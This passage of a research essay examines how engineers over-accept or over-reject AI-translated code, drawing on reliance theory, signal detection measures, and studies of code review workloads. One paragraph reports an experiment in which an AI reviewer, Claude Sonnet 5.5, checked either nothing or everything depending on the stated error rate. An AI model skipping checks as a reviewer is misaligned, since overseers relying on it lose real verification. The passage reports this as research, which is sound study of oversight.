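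A third engineer reads every line of the Python carefully but never opens the Java. This feels diligent and will catch code that is visibly wrong, but it will miss sensible Python that behaves differently from the source. For example, Java's `Math.round(2.5)` returns 3, while Python's `round(2.5)` returns 2, because Python rounds a half to the nearest even number. The engineer can't tell from the Python that the bank's old system rounded halves up.

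Under the rule, reading only the target has a low q. Suppose it takes 0.3 minutes a line and finds 20% of errors, while reading both versions takes 0.5 minutes and finds 60%. Reading both is worth the extra 0.2 minutes whenever p is above 0.2 / (0.4 × 120), or about 0.4%. If 1% of lines are wrong, an engineer who never opens the source is misusing the translation, however long the review takes.

Finally, an engineer may refuse to use the tool at all. This is disuse if translating with the tool would have been better than writing the code by hand, even after counting the time spent on review and the harm from errors that review misses. Refusal can be sensible if the tool handles the source language badly, if the code is confidential and the tool would send it outside the company, or if the engineer needs to learn the system by rewriting it. Line-by-line measures miss this kind of disuse because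 an engineer who never opens the tool has no lines to reject.

A milder form of disuse is throwing away a whole function because one line is wrong. In a twelve-line function, this discards eleven correct lines. The engineer may lose considerable time rewriting the function by hand, but loses very little if the model produces a correct version a minute later. Time lost is therefore a better measure of over-rejection here than the number of lines discarded.

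### Measuring both errors

To test whether highlighting helps, researchers need a translation in which they already know which lines are wrong. They should report separately the share of wrong lines that reviewers accept and the share of correct lines that reviewers reject. If two lines in 200 are wrong, a reviewer who accepts everything is 99% accurate but catches no errors. Counting only caught errors is also misleading, because a reviewer who rejects everything gets a perfect score. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* counted both the defects reviewers found and the issues they wrongly reported.

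Many studies of AI advice don't measure both misuse and disuse. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments chosen because they measured appropriate reliance. Thirteen reported a measure called over-reliance, but only eight reported one called under-reliance.

Some errors get past even a careful check, so the share of wrong lines accepted overstates how often reviewers accept code without checking it adequately. If reviewers who must compare every line with its source still accept 40% of the wrong ones, and reviewers working normally accept 70%, about 30 percentage points come from missing or weaker checks. Recording which source lines reviewers open, and for how long, gives more direct evidence of what they checked.

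The two rates also make it possible to separate discrimination, which is how well a reviewer tells wrong lines from right ones, from a general lean towards accepting or rejecting. Signal detection theory, a statistical account of telling signals from noise, measures discrimination by a quantity called d′. As *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) explains, the basic model treats the evidence for signals and for noise as two bell curves, and d′ is the distance between their centres in standard deviations. A value of zero means that the reviewer cannot tell them apart at all. If H is the share of wrong lines rejected, F the share of right lines rejected, and z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, then

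d′ = z(H) − z(F).

Three invented reviewers show the difference:

| Reviewer | Wrong lines rejected | Right lines rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 70% | 20% | 1.37 |
| Lenient | 40% | 5% | 1.39 |
| Discerning | 70% | 5% | 2.17 |

The suspicious reviewer catches many more errors than the lenient one but is no better at telling errors from correct code. If a new display made lenient reviewers behave like the suspicious one, a study that counted only caught errors would report a success, although the display had merely made people reject more code.

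Neither lean is wrong in itself. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), from an institute developing a commercial test of AI skills, gives a formula for the best one. If the only costs are M for accepting a wrong line and R for rejecting a right one, the reviewer should reject when the evidence is more than

β = ((1 − p) / p) × (R / M)

times as likely to come from a wrong line as from a right one. With p at 1%, R at 5 minutes and M at 120 minutes, β is about 4.1. With p at 10%, it is below 0.4. Researchers often plant errors densely to get enough data, so participants who notice this have good reason to be more suspicious than they would be at work. Their lean in the experiment is then a poor guide to their lean on the job.

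Guo and colleagues make a related distinction, based on how many correct lines each kind of mistake loses. Suppose an engineer's version and the model's differ on 20 lines, with the model right on 14 and the engineer right on the other six. Always taking the model's version gives 14 right lines, and perfect judgement gives 20. The engineer takes the model's version ten times, is right to do so eight times, and ends up with 12 right lines. Taking it on the best ten lines would have given 16. The engineer therefore loses four lines by relying on the model too seldom, which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss, and four by relying on it for the wrong lines, which they call discrimination loss. Telling this engineer to trust the model more would address only the reliance loss.

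That method requires the engineer's own answer, recorded before they see the model's. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 collected this first answer. It is needed because, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out, nobody can infer reliance when the person and the AI already agree. An engineer who would have written `high = size` unaided did not get the error from the model. In a translation review, though, getting a first answer means asking the engineer to translate the code, which removes the reason for using a model.

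Researchers can get round this by randomly assigning some reviewers to a control group, which reviews the same translation with the same errors and time limit but no highlights. They still can't tell what any one person would have done without highlights, but they can measure how many wrong lines the control group accepts and how many right lines it rejects. Without that comparison, if reviewers with highlights accept 40% of wrong lines, researchers can't tell whether the highlights raised or lowered the figure, since it might have been 30% or 60% without them.

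### Why stated trust and acceptance rates are poor substitutes

Questionnaires are easier to use than planted errors, but newer studies find the same gap between answers and behaviour that Skitka found. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' stated reliance on an AI correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed its advice, accounting for 18% of the variation. Answers can even contradict behaviour, as with the students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), who doubted the competence of AI systems but relied on them heavily.

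Code reviewers may show a similar gap between what they say and what they do. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 64.9% of practitioners said they initially trust AI-written changes less than changes written by people. When Singh and colleagues labelled revisions as coming from an AI or a person, they found no statistically supported effect on what reviewers accepted. The two studies had different participants and tasks, so their results don't directly contradict each other, but they are a reason not to treat stated caution as evidence of careful review.

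Acceptance rates record reviewers' behaviour but not whether the code was correct. If five lines in 100 are wrong, a reviewer who rejects exactly those five has the same 95% acceptance rate as one who rejects five correct lines and accepts every error.

Acceptance rates also partly reflect habit. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) found that accepted suggestions tended to come from developers and projects with high past acceptance rates. In many coding tools, developers can also still change or delete a suggestion after pressing "accept". According to *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code*, they make most of their edits soon after accepting a suggestion, with a steep drop after 15 minutes, and tend either to keep nearly all of it or to delete it. Some developers probably accept code so they can look at it properly, so a researcher who counts the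 click as reliance would record misuse before the review had begun.

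## What carries over from cockpit and factory to code review

Applying Parasuraman and Riley's account to an engineer who reads a translation requires five claims:

1. Reviewers decide for themselves how far to rely on the translation.
2. An error they miss can go on to do harm.
3. People reading a program overlook faults in the way that people watching gauges do.
4. The translator is right so often that checking seldom turns anything up.
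5. Other work competes for the reviewer's attention.

The two settings differ in ways that bear on each claim.

| | Cockpit or plant | Review of translated code |
|---|---|---|
| Time to decide | Often seconds | Hours or days, unless a queue builds up |
| Testing the output before it takes effect | Rarely possible | Usual |
| Machine errors | Rare | Common in early translators, rarer now |
| When an error shows | Within seconds, or after a day | At once, or after years |
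| Second check | Another crew member | Tests, a colleague, often another AI |
| Choice of tool | The employer installs it, and the operator can often switch it off | The employer may require it, and the engineer decides how closely to check |
| Task | Watching a process that changes | Reading a text that stays still |

### Who decides to rely on the translation

Parasuraman and Riley define use as a voluntary choice, but many engineers no longer choose their tools. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) mentions that Coinbase dismissed engineers who did not adopt AI coding tools. An engineer required to use these tools can still choose how closely to read each line, so misuse remains possible.

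Disuse is harder to see in code review than in a factory. Lee and See cite paper mills where some operators rejected the automated controllers, and a manager could observe this directly. An engineer who distrusts a translator they are required to use can leave it on and quietly rewrite its output.

### Whether a missed error does harm

Reviewers usually have more time than pilots. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied people who repeatedly reviewed AI-written pull requests (proposed changes awaiting approval). The median time from opening a request to reviewing it was 3.9 hours in each person's earlier reviews and 13.5 hours in the later ones. Much of that time was probably waiting, so the figures show that reviewers seldom had to answer at once, but not how long they spent reading.

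Engineers can also run code before it takes effect, so a failed test may still warn a reviewer who has read none of it. This is the strongest reason to expect misuse to do less harm in code review than in a cockpit. But some respondents to *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* described faults that running the code did not reveal, and only people who had set aside time to read the code caught them. One experienced respondent gave up on a careful review because of a confidently worded summary.

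Errors that tests miss may stay hidden for a long time. The crew of the *Royal Majesty* had 24 hours to notice that they were off course, whereas the faulty `find` could run for years. Until the error is found, the reviewer learns nothing from it. If a reviewer accepts 100 functions and never hears that two of them are wrong, they have seen what look like 100 successes.

A second checker might catch what the first missed, and that checker is now often a machine. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 AI-written pull requests in popular GitHub projects and found that AI agents had written 72% of the review comments. An AI reviewer may also stop looking when errors are rare. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) told Claude Sonnet 5.5 how often the drafts it was checking contained errors. In almost every review, the model checked either nothing or everything, and it switched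 near the error rate at which checking stopped being worthwhile. This experiment is not direct evidence about people.

Adding people doesn't always help either. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an attempt to improve searches for rare targets by having people work in pairs, which did not raise detection. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that pooling more people's judgements usually reduced misses, but not when individuals already missed more than half of the rare cases. Code review has an advantage because one objection can stop a change. If each reviewer independently misses 60% of errors, 36% get past two reviewers when either can object, while 65% get past a majority vote of three. The advantage shrinks if each reviewer reads less carefully because the other is there.

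### Reading a program and watching a gauge

Reviewers ought to do better than the participants in the gauge experiments did, for two reasons. Faults in those experiments disappeared after ten seconds, whereas a program stays on the screen until the reviewer has finished. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* draws the same distinction between laboratory vigilance tasks, where signals soon disappear, and medical screening, where the image remains until the examiner moves on. The participants also did well when supervising was their only task, and a reviewer normally reads one change at a time.

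Research on visual search gives a reason to doubt this. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which people looked for a target in a series of images. They missed it 7% of the time when it appeared in half the images, and 30% of the time when it appeared in 1% of them. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. It also affects trained radiologists and airport security staff, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. People can therefore overlook rare faults in a still image even without a second task to distract them.

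Part of the low-prevalence effect may be a sensible adjustment. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that when targets are rare, people become less willing to report one, so they find fewer targets but also raise fewer false alarms. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, also analyse the effect as a shift in this willingness. A code reviewer who makes the same adjustment isn't necessarily misusing the translation.

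However, people also search less thoroughly when targets are rare, looking at fewer objects in each image and deciding sooner that nothing is there. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials, and attributed most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. A reviewer who skips a worthwhile check because their mind has wandered is misusing the translation.

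### Why better translators bring the problem back

In the gauge experiments, people supervised the steady computer badly even when it missed seven of sixteen faults, but early code translators failed more often than that. TransCoder got about two in three functions wrong when translating Java into Python, so a reviewer who assumed the next function was faulty would usually have been right.

The COBOL results for GPT-oss-120B show how that changes. At the reported rates, 986 of 1,000 translations would compile, and 91 of those, about one in eleven, would be wrong. Suppose tests expose 73 of the 91 and the engineer sets those functions aside for repair. The reviewer then reads the other 913 functions, of which 18, about one in fifty, are wrong. The compiler and the tests have removed the easiest errors to detect, so the remaining ones are likely to be harder to find as well as rarer.

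A better translator can still leave fewer errors in the program, even if reviewers miss a larger share of them. If Wolfe's miss rates applied to code, reviewers checking 1,000 functions would miss 35 errors when half the functions were wrong, but only three when 1% were wrong. Had they stayed as alert as before, they would have missed 0.7 on average. The low-prevalence effect would thus add 2.3 missed errors per 1,000 functions, which could be serious in a payment routine and trivial in a throwaway script.

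### Rare faults in code inspection

The classic evidence on code inspection comes from code with many defects. *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?*, a 2020 study, cites Michael Fagan's 1976 work, in which inspectors found 38 defects per thousand lines. At that density, an inspector could expect to find a defect within a few pages.

Reviewers miss many faults even in short changes. In *First Come First Served* (2022), 106 participants reviewed a change with two planted bugs in different files. Fifty-two found one bug, 50 found the other, and 30 found neither. One bug was easier to find when its file came first, but file order made no significant difference for the other. More than 70% of participants thought the position of each bug had not affected them. Reviewers' attention can evidently decline during a review without their noticing.

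The closest test of what happens when reviewers don't expect a fault is a security study, *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021). Braz, Fregnan and colleagues asked 146 people to review about 140 lines of Java for managing employees' holidays. The code didn't check outside input, so in one version an attacker could insert commands into a database query, and in the other a user could gain by entering a negative number. The researchers didn't mention security until participants had finished. They then told them the code contained a vulnerability, without saying which kind, and offered a second look.

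Many people who had missed the flaw found it after the warning, so they probably knew enough to recognise it but had not been looking for it. The second look also gave them more time, which may explain some of the improvement. Sixty participants still missed the flaw, probably because they lacked knowledge or skill, a problem that the research on complacency does not address.

Neither experiment varied how often faults occurred, so the claim that reviewers miss a larger share of faults as faults become rarer still rests on evidence from visual search. In visual search a person has to recognise a target, whereas a code reviewer often has to work out what the code does.

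GitHub records offer indirect evidence that reviewers relax with experience. Yu and colleagues followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of AI-written pull requests. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the last, and comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same period, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general. The pull requests had not become smaller either.

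Yu and colleagues think habituation explains this better than justified trust, because people who approved more also commented less. That inference is weak, because a reviewer who finds fewer faults also has less to comment on and more reason to approve. All the main AI agents received updates during the study, and Yu and colleagues had no measure of whether the agents' code improved. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) also looked for habituation and found a change in what reviewers approved, but no decline in the language of their comments.

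### A company that doubled its output

In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8% of 239 reviewers said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common. A study by He and colleagues measured such an increase at a software company with several hundred engineers. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double output within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. Merging a pull request adds its code to the product. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

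Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. AI may not account for all of that increase. He et al. compared developers with colleagues whose AI use had not changed in the same month, and estimated that AI had raised output by a factor of about 1.5. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers had not simply split their work into smaller pieces.

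The number of pull requests at the company grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. Throughout the period, reviewers approved about half of all pull requests without comment. The share reviewed by AI rose from 19% to 84%.

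Given the growth in volume, these percentages mean that roughly 1.7 times as many pull requests received a human comment as before, and roughly nine times as many received no human review. People did more detailed reviewing in total, but it covered a much smaller share of the code.

A shortage of reviewers explains this pattern better than extra trust in AI does, although late in the study the company also began approving some changes automatically. When He and colleagues compared AI-written pull requests with others of similar size by the same author in the same month, the AI-written ones were about as likely to receive a human review, received about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer to get from first review to merging.

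Other companies show a similar decline. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 224 organisations that develop AI or have notable AI projects. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 rate on pull requests with traceable AI use, and to 46% on other pull requests. The decline in both groups also points to workload, although the second group would include any AI-written code that left no trace.

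Reviewers probably miss more faults when they have less time. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) compared reviews in Google's Chromium OS project that caught a vulnerability with reviews that missed one. The chance of catching a vulnerability rose with the length of the review and fell with the number of directories the change touched. Reviewers choose how long to spend, so the comparison cannot prove that extra time led them to catch more.

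He and colleagues cite Parasuraman and Riley's work as a warning that people come to misuse automation when they cannot keep up with supervising it. "Abuse" may be a better term for what the company did, because its target covered output but not review, and the reviewers had to do the extra work. An engineer with twice as many changes to read also gives up more by spending ten minutes on one, so skipping some checks may be the best use of the time available. In that case, a manager who wants more careful review has to provide more reviewers or accept less code.

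### What reverts can show about over-acceptance

At the company He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo earlier changes, declined slightly as output grew. Reverts also did not make up a larger share of developers' pull requests after the developers adopted AI. A large increase in badly broken code would probably have raised these figures, so they are good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. *The Impact of LLM-Assistants on Software Developer Productivity* (Mohamed, Assi and Guizani, 2026) reviewed 39 earlier studies and found contradictory results on code quality and few studies that followed teams over time, so two years of data from this company are valuable.

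Reverts are much less informative about over-acceptance. An accepted error leads to a revert only if someone notices it, traces it to a particular change and undoes that change instead of repairing it. Suppose the share of changes with an accepted error doubles from 2% to 4%, and a tenth of those errors lead to reverts. If teams also revert 2% of changes for other reasons, the revert rate rises only from 2.2% to 2.4%.

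Growth in the number of pull requests can hide even that increase. The company's volume grew about 9% a month. If reverts typically come a month after the original change, dividing a month's reverts by that month's pull requests understates the true revert rate by about 8%.

A steady revert rate can also hide reviewers getting worse at catching errors. If 4% of changes contain an error and reviewers miss 40% of those errors, 1.6% of changes are merged with an error. If the code improves so that only 2% of changes contain an error, but reviewers now miss 80% of them, the result is still 1.6%, and the revert rate would stay the same.

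Follow-up repairs have similar limits as evidence. Developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix within a week of merging an AI-written change than after merging other changes. They were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature, which suggests they were simply busier. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold with AI use, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests, but the researchers could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones.

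Most of this work was ordinary development, and reverts are even less informative for translated code. A fault like the one in `find` can stay hidden for longer than the ten months between the company's announcement and the end of the data. By the time it appears, the bank may have switched off the old system, in which case engineers would repair the Python instead of returning to the Java.

### Five predictions

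If Parasuraman and Riley's account carries over to code review, it should predict how reviewers behave in experiments. The predictions below compare people who review the same translated code, except where the comparison requires the number or kind of errors to differ.

1. Reviewers will miss a larger share of the same planted errors when one function in 50 is wrong than when one in two is. They will also reject fewer correct functions. If they miss the same share at both rates, the argument from rare errors does not apply to code.

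2. When reviewers have half as much time per function, the share of wrong lines they accept will rise by more percentage points than the share of correct lines they reject. If time pressure mainly makes them reject more code, the prediction is wrong.

3. An obvious error among the first five functions will lead reviewers to reject more correct lines later than a subtle error in the same place, even if they learn about both. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites two studies in which people judged a model less accurate after it failed at something easy. The prediction fails if both kinds of error have the same effect.

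4. Engineers who are fluent in the target language will rewrite more correct lines than less fluent colleagues, because they have more confidence in their own skill. They will catch more errors that are visible in the target code alone, such as a misspelt variable, but hardly more of those that show only against the source, such as a fee of 25 copied as 20. The prediction fails if fluent engineers rewrite no more correct lines, or if their advantage is as large for the fee as for the variable.

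5. Suppose two tools highlight the same wrong lines, but half of one tool's highlighted lines are wrong and only a tenth of the other's are. Reviewers will check a smaller share of the second tool's highlighted lines and so miss more of the errors it marked. Even a one-in-ten chance of an error usually justifies a half-minute check, so skipping those lines would be disuse of the highlighting. The prediction fails if reviewers check both tools' marks equally often.

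## How engineers accept and reject imperfect translations

Two studies at IBM come closest to testing these predictions, because their participants worked with code that a machine had translated from Java into Python. Both used TransCoder, which is now outdated, so their evidence about translators is only of historical interest. Most later studies of how engineers check AI-written code are larger, but few involve translation.

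### What eleven engineers made of the marks

In their 2021 interviews, Weisz and colleagues showed eleven engineers three versions of the prototype, always in the same order. The first gave the plain translation, the second showed low-confidence tokens in red, and the third had menus offering alternative translations of some doubtful passages. Participants thought aloud as they explored each version. They knew that the translation came from an AI system and might be imperfect.

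The engineers expected to accept the AI's code as they would a colleague's, after reviewing and testing it. One would have been satisfied if the translation gave the same output as the original on five or six test cases. Another said he tests any code he is given. Several were curious about how the model worked but did not think they needed to know. None had used a code-generating AI before, so they were predicting how they would behave.

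The engineers' lack of interest in the model caused confusion once the red marks appeared. Many assumed that a program following fixed rules had produced the translation, and they could not see why it would have low confidence in a comment, a bracket or a quotation mark. One engineer objected to a mark on an assignment that he would have written "with 100% confidence". Comments can be marked because they can be worded in many ways, so no single wording has a high generation probability, even though the wording does not affect what the program does.

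Six of the eleven participants doubted at first that the marks were accurate or useful. Some changed their minds after seeing the alternatives, which showed that the model had marked places where it had more than one candidate. Others liked the marks from the start as a checklist of places to look.

At least two participants found the logic error, a faulty `d[i] = i` inside a loop, while comparing the alternatives. Another noticed an extra space in an error message. Participants had already looked at the same function twice before the alternatives appeared, so rereading it may have helped as much as the menus did. Nobody had asked participants to approve or reject the code, so those who missed the error did not over-accept it.

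Most participants wanted the tool despite its mistakes, as long as it gave them a head start. One said he would rather do the work himself if the translation was "egregiously wrong". Rejecting a translation for that reason would not be disuse, because repairing it could take longer than starting again.

### Thirty minutes with a faulty translation

Weisz, Muller and colleagues (2022), in *Better Together?*, ran an experiment instead of interviews. Each of 32 people who wrote code at IBM translated two data structures from Java to Python, one with TransCoder's output and one without. The structures were a trie, which stores words by their shared beginnings, and a priority queue, which returns the most urgent item first. Half the participants received one machine translation and half received five. Within each group, half received worse translations.

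Each task lasted 30 minutes. The researchers chose that limit after trials showed it was enough time to make progress but not to finish. Participants could search the web and run their code. Afterwards the researchers repaired every file until it passed their unit tests, and counted the errors they fixed. Their error rate is the number of errors per line of code, counting missing methods and documentation as errors.

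| | TransCoder's output, unedited | Participants with AI | Participants without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors per line | .37 | .31 | .63 |
| Methods that worked without repair | 47.1% | 50.9% | 31.4% |

The paper gives the last figure as 31.4% in a table but 34.1% in the results text. The table is probably right, since only 31.4% fits the reported 62.1% improvement.

On average, the machine's unedited output had a lower error rate than the code of participants working alone, so most of the gap between .31 and .63 came from starting with the translations. To see what the engineers added, Weisz and colleagues compared each participant's final code with the translations that person had received. Seventeen of the 32 participants ended with a lower error rate than their best translation, by an average of .11 errors per line. Six ended within the range of their translations, and nine ended with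 a higher error rate than their worst translation, by an average of .04. In their conclusion, Weisz and colleagues write that 59% improved on the machine's output, but 17 of 32 is 53%.

The 16 engineers who received a single translation allow the cleanest before-and-after comparison. In half an hour, they reduced the number of errors but did not make more of the code work. On average, by the paper's figures, the translations they were given had .38 errors per line, and 50.5% of the methods worked. When they finished, the code had .32 errors per line, and 50.2% of the methods worked.

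The kinds of error also differed. Multiplying out the paper's percentages gives these approximate counts over 32 files in each condition:

| Kind of error | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Mistranslated logic, such as a wrong assignment, loop or condition | 112 | 281 |
| Java habits left in the Python | 331 | 181 |
| Missing code or documentation | 275 | 71 |
| Code with no counterpart in the Java | 24 | 64 |

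(The paper also counts each method that failed its tests as an error, which adds 204 without AI and 166 with it.)

Mistranslated logic made up 11.8% of all errors without AI and 36.8% with it. The number of these errors also rose, about two and a half times. People working without AI left more of the program unwritten, so they had fewer chances to get its logic wrong. Much of the faulty logic in the AI-assisted files probably came from TransCoder, because the participants who improved on its output had removed errors of every kind in roughly equal proportion. The engineer who reported `size` in place of `size - 1` warned that a reader skimming the code might easily miss such differences.

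### Misuse, disuse or too little time

The errors left in these files look like over-acceptance, but that is hard to establish because the time limit kept participants from checking everything. A sensible engineer with half an hour fixes what seems most urgent and leaves the rest. Weisz and colleagues report that some people spent so long reading the translation that they had no time left to write tests or compare it with the Java, which is a poor use of time rather than too much trust in the machine.

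Many participants never ran their code, which is harder to excuse because doing so would have exposed many of the errors. TransCoder's output was complete enough to run, and running a file takes seconds, so even a small chance of finding a fault justifies it. This is the best evidence of misuse in the experiment, though it would be stronger if the paper reported how many people skipped this step and whether they ended with worse code.

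Some participants also felt that they did not need to look at the Java source once they had the translation. One reported using the AI's Python "significantly more than the source". Leaving the source unread is a second sign of misuse, but again nobody counted how many errors were missed as a result.

Overtrust does not explain these lapses well. Of the 32 participants, 29 rated the translations acceptable or better, but 21 also said the translations had errors "somewhat" or "a great deal". Like Skitka's students, they knew the machine made mistakes and still left out checks that would have found them.

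Nine people did worse than their translations, but without a record of which correct lines they removed and why, we cannot attribute this to disuse, that is, to rejecting good code. One participant did delete documentation that the instructions had asked for, and others assembled a file from pieces of five translations and left some pieces out. But an engineer who was halfway through a sound repair when time ran out would also have scored worse than the machine.

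The clearest case against disuse comes from two participants whom the researchers left out of the comparison between conditions. Without the tool, they gave up after 13 and 17 minutes because they didn't know enough Python. Both improved on the translation when they had one to start from, and would have finished with almost nothing if they had refused it.

Recent practice with Python was the only characteristic that predicted who would improve on the machine's translation. The odds were 15.3 times as high for people who had used Python in the past month as for those who had used it only within the past year. The paper reports this as "15.3 times more likely", but the figure is a ratio of odds. With only 32 people, the estimate is very uncertain. The two who gave up without AI also show that weak Python did not rule out a useful review.

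### Accepting code because it passes its tests

The engineers interviewed in 2021 planned to rely on review and tests. Newer translators run their own tests before anyone sees the code, but Hassnain (2026), in *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C*, shows that this can still leave a good deal for an engineer to check. He surveyed 34 translators that use language models and found eleven that had released both the C and the Rust in a form he could run. He ran each pair of programs on the same generated inputs and compared all their output, counting a difference only where the C language defines what the original should do.

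All eleven had released defective translations. Hassnain found 160 defects, 93 of them outright errors on ordinary inputs. The translators' own checks had accepted 86 defective translations. In 81 of these, the released check never tried an input that exposed the defect, and in three more it tried one but compared only part of the output. An engineer who wanted five or six matching test cases could have been satisfied with any of these programs.

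Only one of the 34 translators came with a report of someone testing its check, so users of the others had little basis for deciding how much of the translated code they could leave unread when it passed. For important code, they would need to test the translation on inputs that the translator had not used to repair it.

In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026) analysed 527 accounts in which scientists described one task they had given to an AI tool and how they had judged the result. The scientists mentioned running the code in 52.8% of accounts, automated tests in 3% and review by another person in 2%. They were not professional software engineers, and their tasks were mostly data handling, plotting, debugging and calculation. They may have made other checks that they did not mention.

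How confident scientists rated themselves in their own evaluation was not reliably related to the checks they described. Their confidence rose with their trust in the tool and in their ability to do the task alone. A person who feels sure of having checked a translation may therefore be reporting general confidence, so a manager should ask what they ran and what they compared.

Surveys of software professionals suggest more caution. In *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors*, de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues (2026) surveyed 119 practitioners, who said they turn to a language model before documentation or colleagues but still verify its output. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 61.1% said they demand more evidence for AI-written changes than for human-written ones. If some doubt remained, 43.9% would block an AI-written change, while 19.4% would block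 a human-written one. Blocking more changes should let fewer errors through, but it also delays more correct code, and a survey cannot show whether the benefit outweighs the delay.

Caution also varies with experience. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, between 9.7% and 12.9% of respondents with up to seven years' experience said they read every line thoroughly before running the code, compared with 50.0% of those with eight to fifteen years and 53.3% of those with more. Respondents who more often accepted code because it "looks right" also reported more subtle bugs (a rank correlation of .66).

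### What reading achieves

Extra attention does not guarantee a better check. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, de Oliveira Neto et al., 2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 practitioners as they reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines each. People had written all the code, but labels attributed some passages to an AI tool. For each of these passages, some participants saw the label and others did not.

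Participants looked at labelled passages for longer, by up to 60% (about 15 seconds) in a complex one. Their eye movements between resting points stayed the same length, and Khojah and colleagues conclude that the reading was no more thorough. That conclusion is open to doubt, since someone who reads a passage twice in equally small steps has arguably checked it more carefully. Counting the faults that participants caught would have shown whether they checked more carefully, but the researchers planted faults without scoring whether anyone found them. The display also highlighted the labelled passages, so the colour may have attracted some of the extra attention.

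The interviews afterwards suggest that trust can affect which faults a reviewer looks for. Participants who trusted AI more expected sound logic and untidy code, so they concentrated on readability and style, while those who trusted it less worked through the logic. If reviewers of a translation behave the same way, the trusting ones will focus on awkward code and pass over a tidy line like `high = size`.

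People often miss errors even when finding them is their whole task. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) reports an experiment with 86 Python programmers. An assertion is a line that states what must be true at some point in a program, for example that a position lies within a list. Participants judged 74% of correct assertions accurately but only 49% of incorrect ones, and they were about equally confident in both kinds of judgement. If each judgement was a verdict of right or wrong, they rejected 49% of the wrong assertions and 26% of the right ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.6, indicating poor discrimination between the two.

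These programmers did make the check, so this was not misuse. The result is a rough guide to q, the chance that a check finds an error. If a half-minute comparison finds 49% of errors instead of 60%, the threshold for making it rises only from 0.7% to about 0.85%, assuming the same 120-minute loss. The comparison would still be worthwhile, but it would miss about half of the errors. The programmers' equal confidence also gives them no clue to which verdicts they should revisit. They were judging assertions rather than translations, but both tasks require working out what code does.

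There is little direct evidence on how people judge modern translations. In *Raw Pointer Rewriting with LLMs for Translating C to Safer Rust* (2025), ten volunteers with experience of Rust each judged 20 rewrites of raw pointers, which are memory addresses that the Rust compiler does not check for safety. They had explanations written by the language model GPT-4o mini, as well as Rust's documentation. Each volunteer took about 45 minutes. All ten confirmed that the rewritten code behaved as before.

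The paper treats the unanimous verdict as support for its tool, and the rewrites may well have been correct. But none of them contained a planted error, so the verdict does not show that the volunteers would have noticed one. If they had been as good at spotting errors as the programmers who judged assertions, a volunteer with two faulty rewrites among the 20 would have accepted both about one time in four. The explanations could have raised that figure by making a faulty rewrite sound reasonable.

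### Changes that nobody accepts or rejects

Engineers at work, unlike laboratory participants, can leave a proposed change without accepting or rejecting it. *Hybrid LLM–Deterministic Pipelines for Enterprise-Scale Code Migration at Bloomberg* (Corchero, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two campaigns in which a central team used language models to prepare 2,333 pull requests and sent them to the teams that owned the code. One campaign moved C++ projects to a new build system, the software that assembles a program from its files. The other changed how Python programs were packaged for installation. Neither campaign translated programs from one language to another. The researchers recorded the outcome of each request at least two months after it was opened.

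| | C++ build system | Python packaging |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 2,039 | 294 |
| Merged | 34.2% | 10.5% |
| Rejected | 8.1% | 21.8% |
| No decision | 57.7% | 67.7% |

Most teams had not decided whether to merge their translations, so counting every unmerged one as rejected would greatly overstate disuse. The migrations had no deadline, and each team had to review, test and deploy a change whose benefits were long-term and mostly went to the company as a whole. The central team estimated that a C++ migration took about two days by hand, but the owners had not planned to spend that time, so the tool added a review to their work instead of saving them two days. Leaving the review request open can be a reasonable choice for a busy team, even if the company would gain from merging the change.

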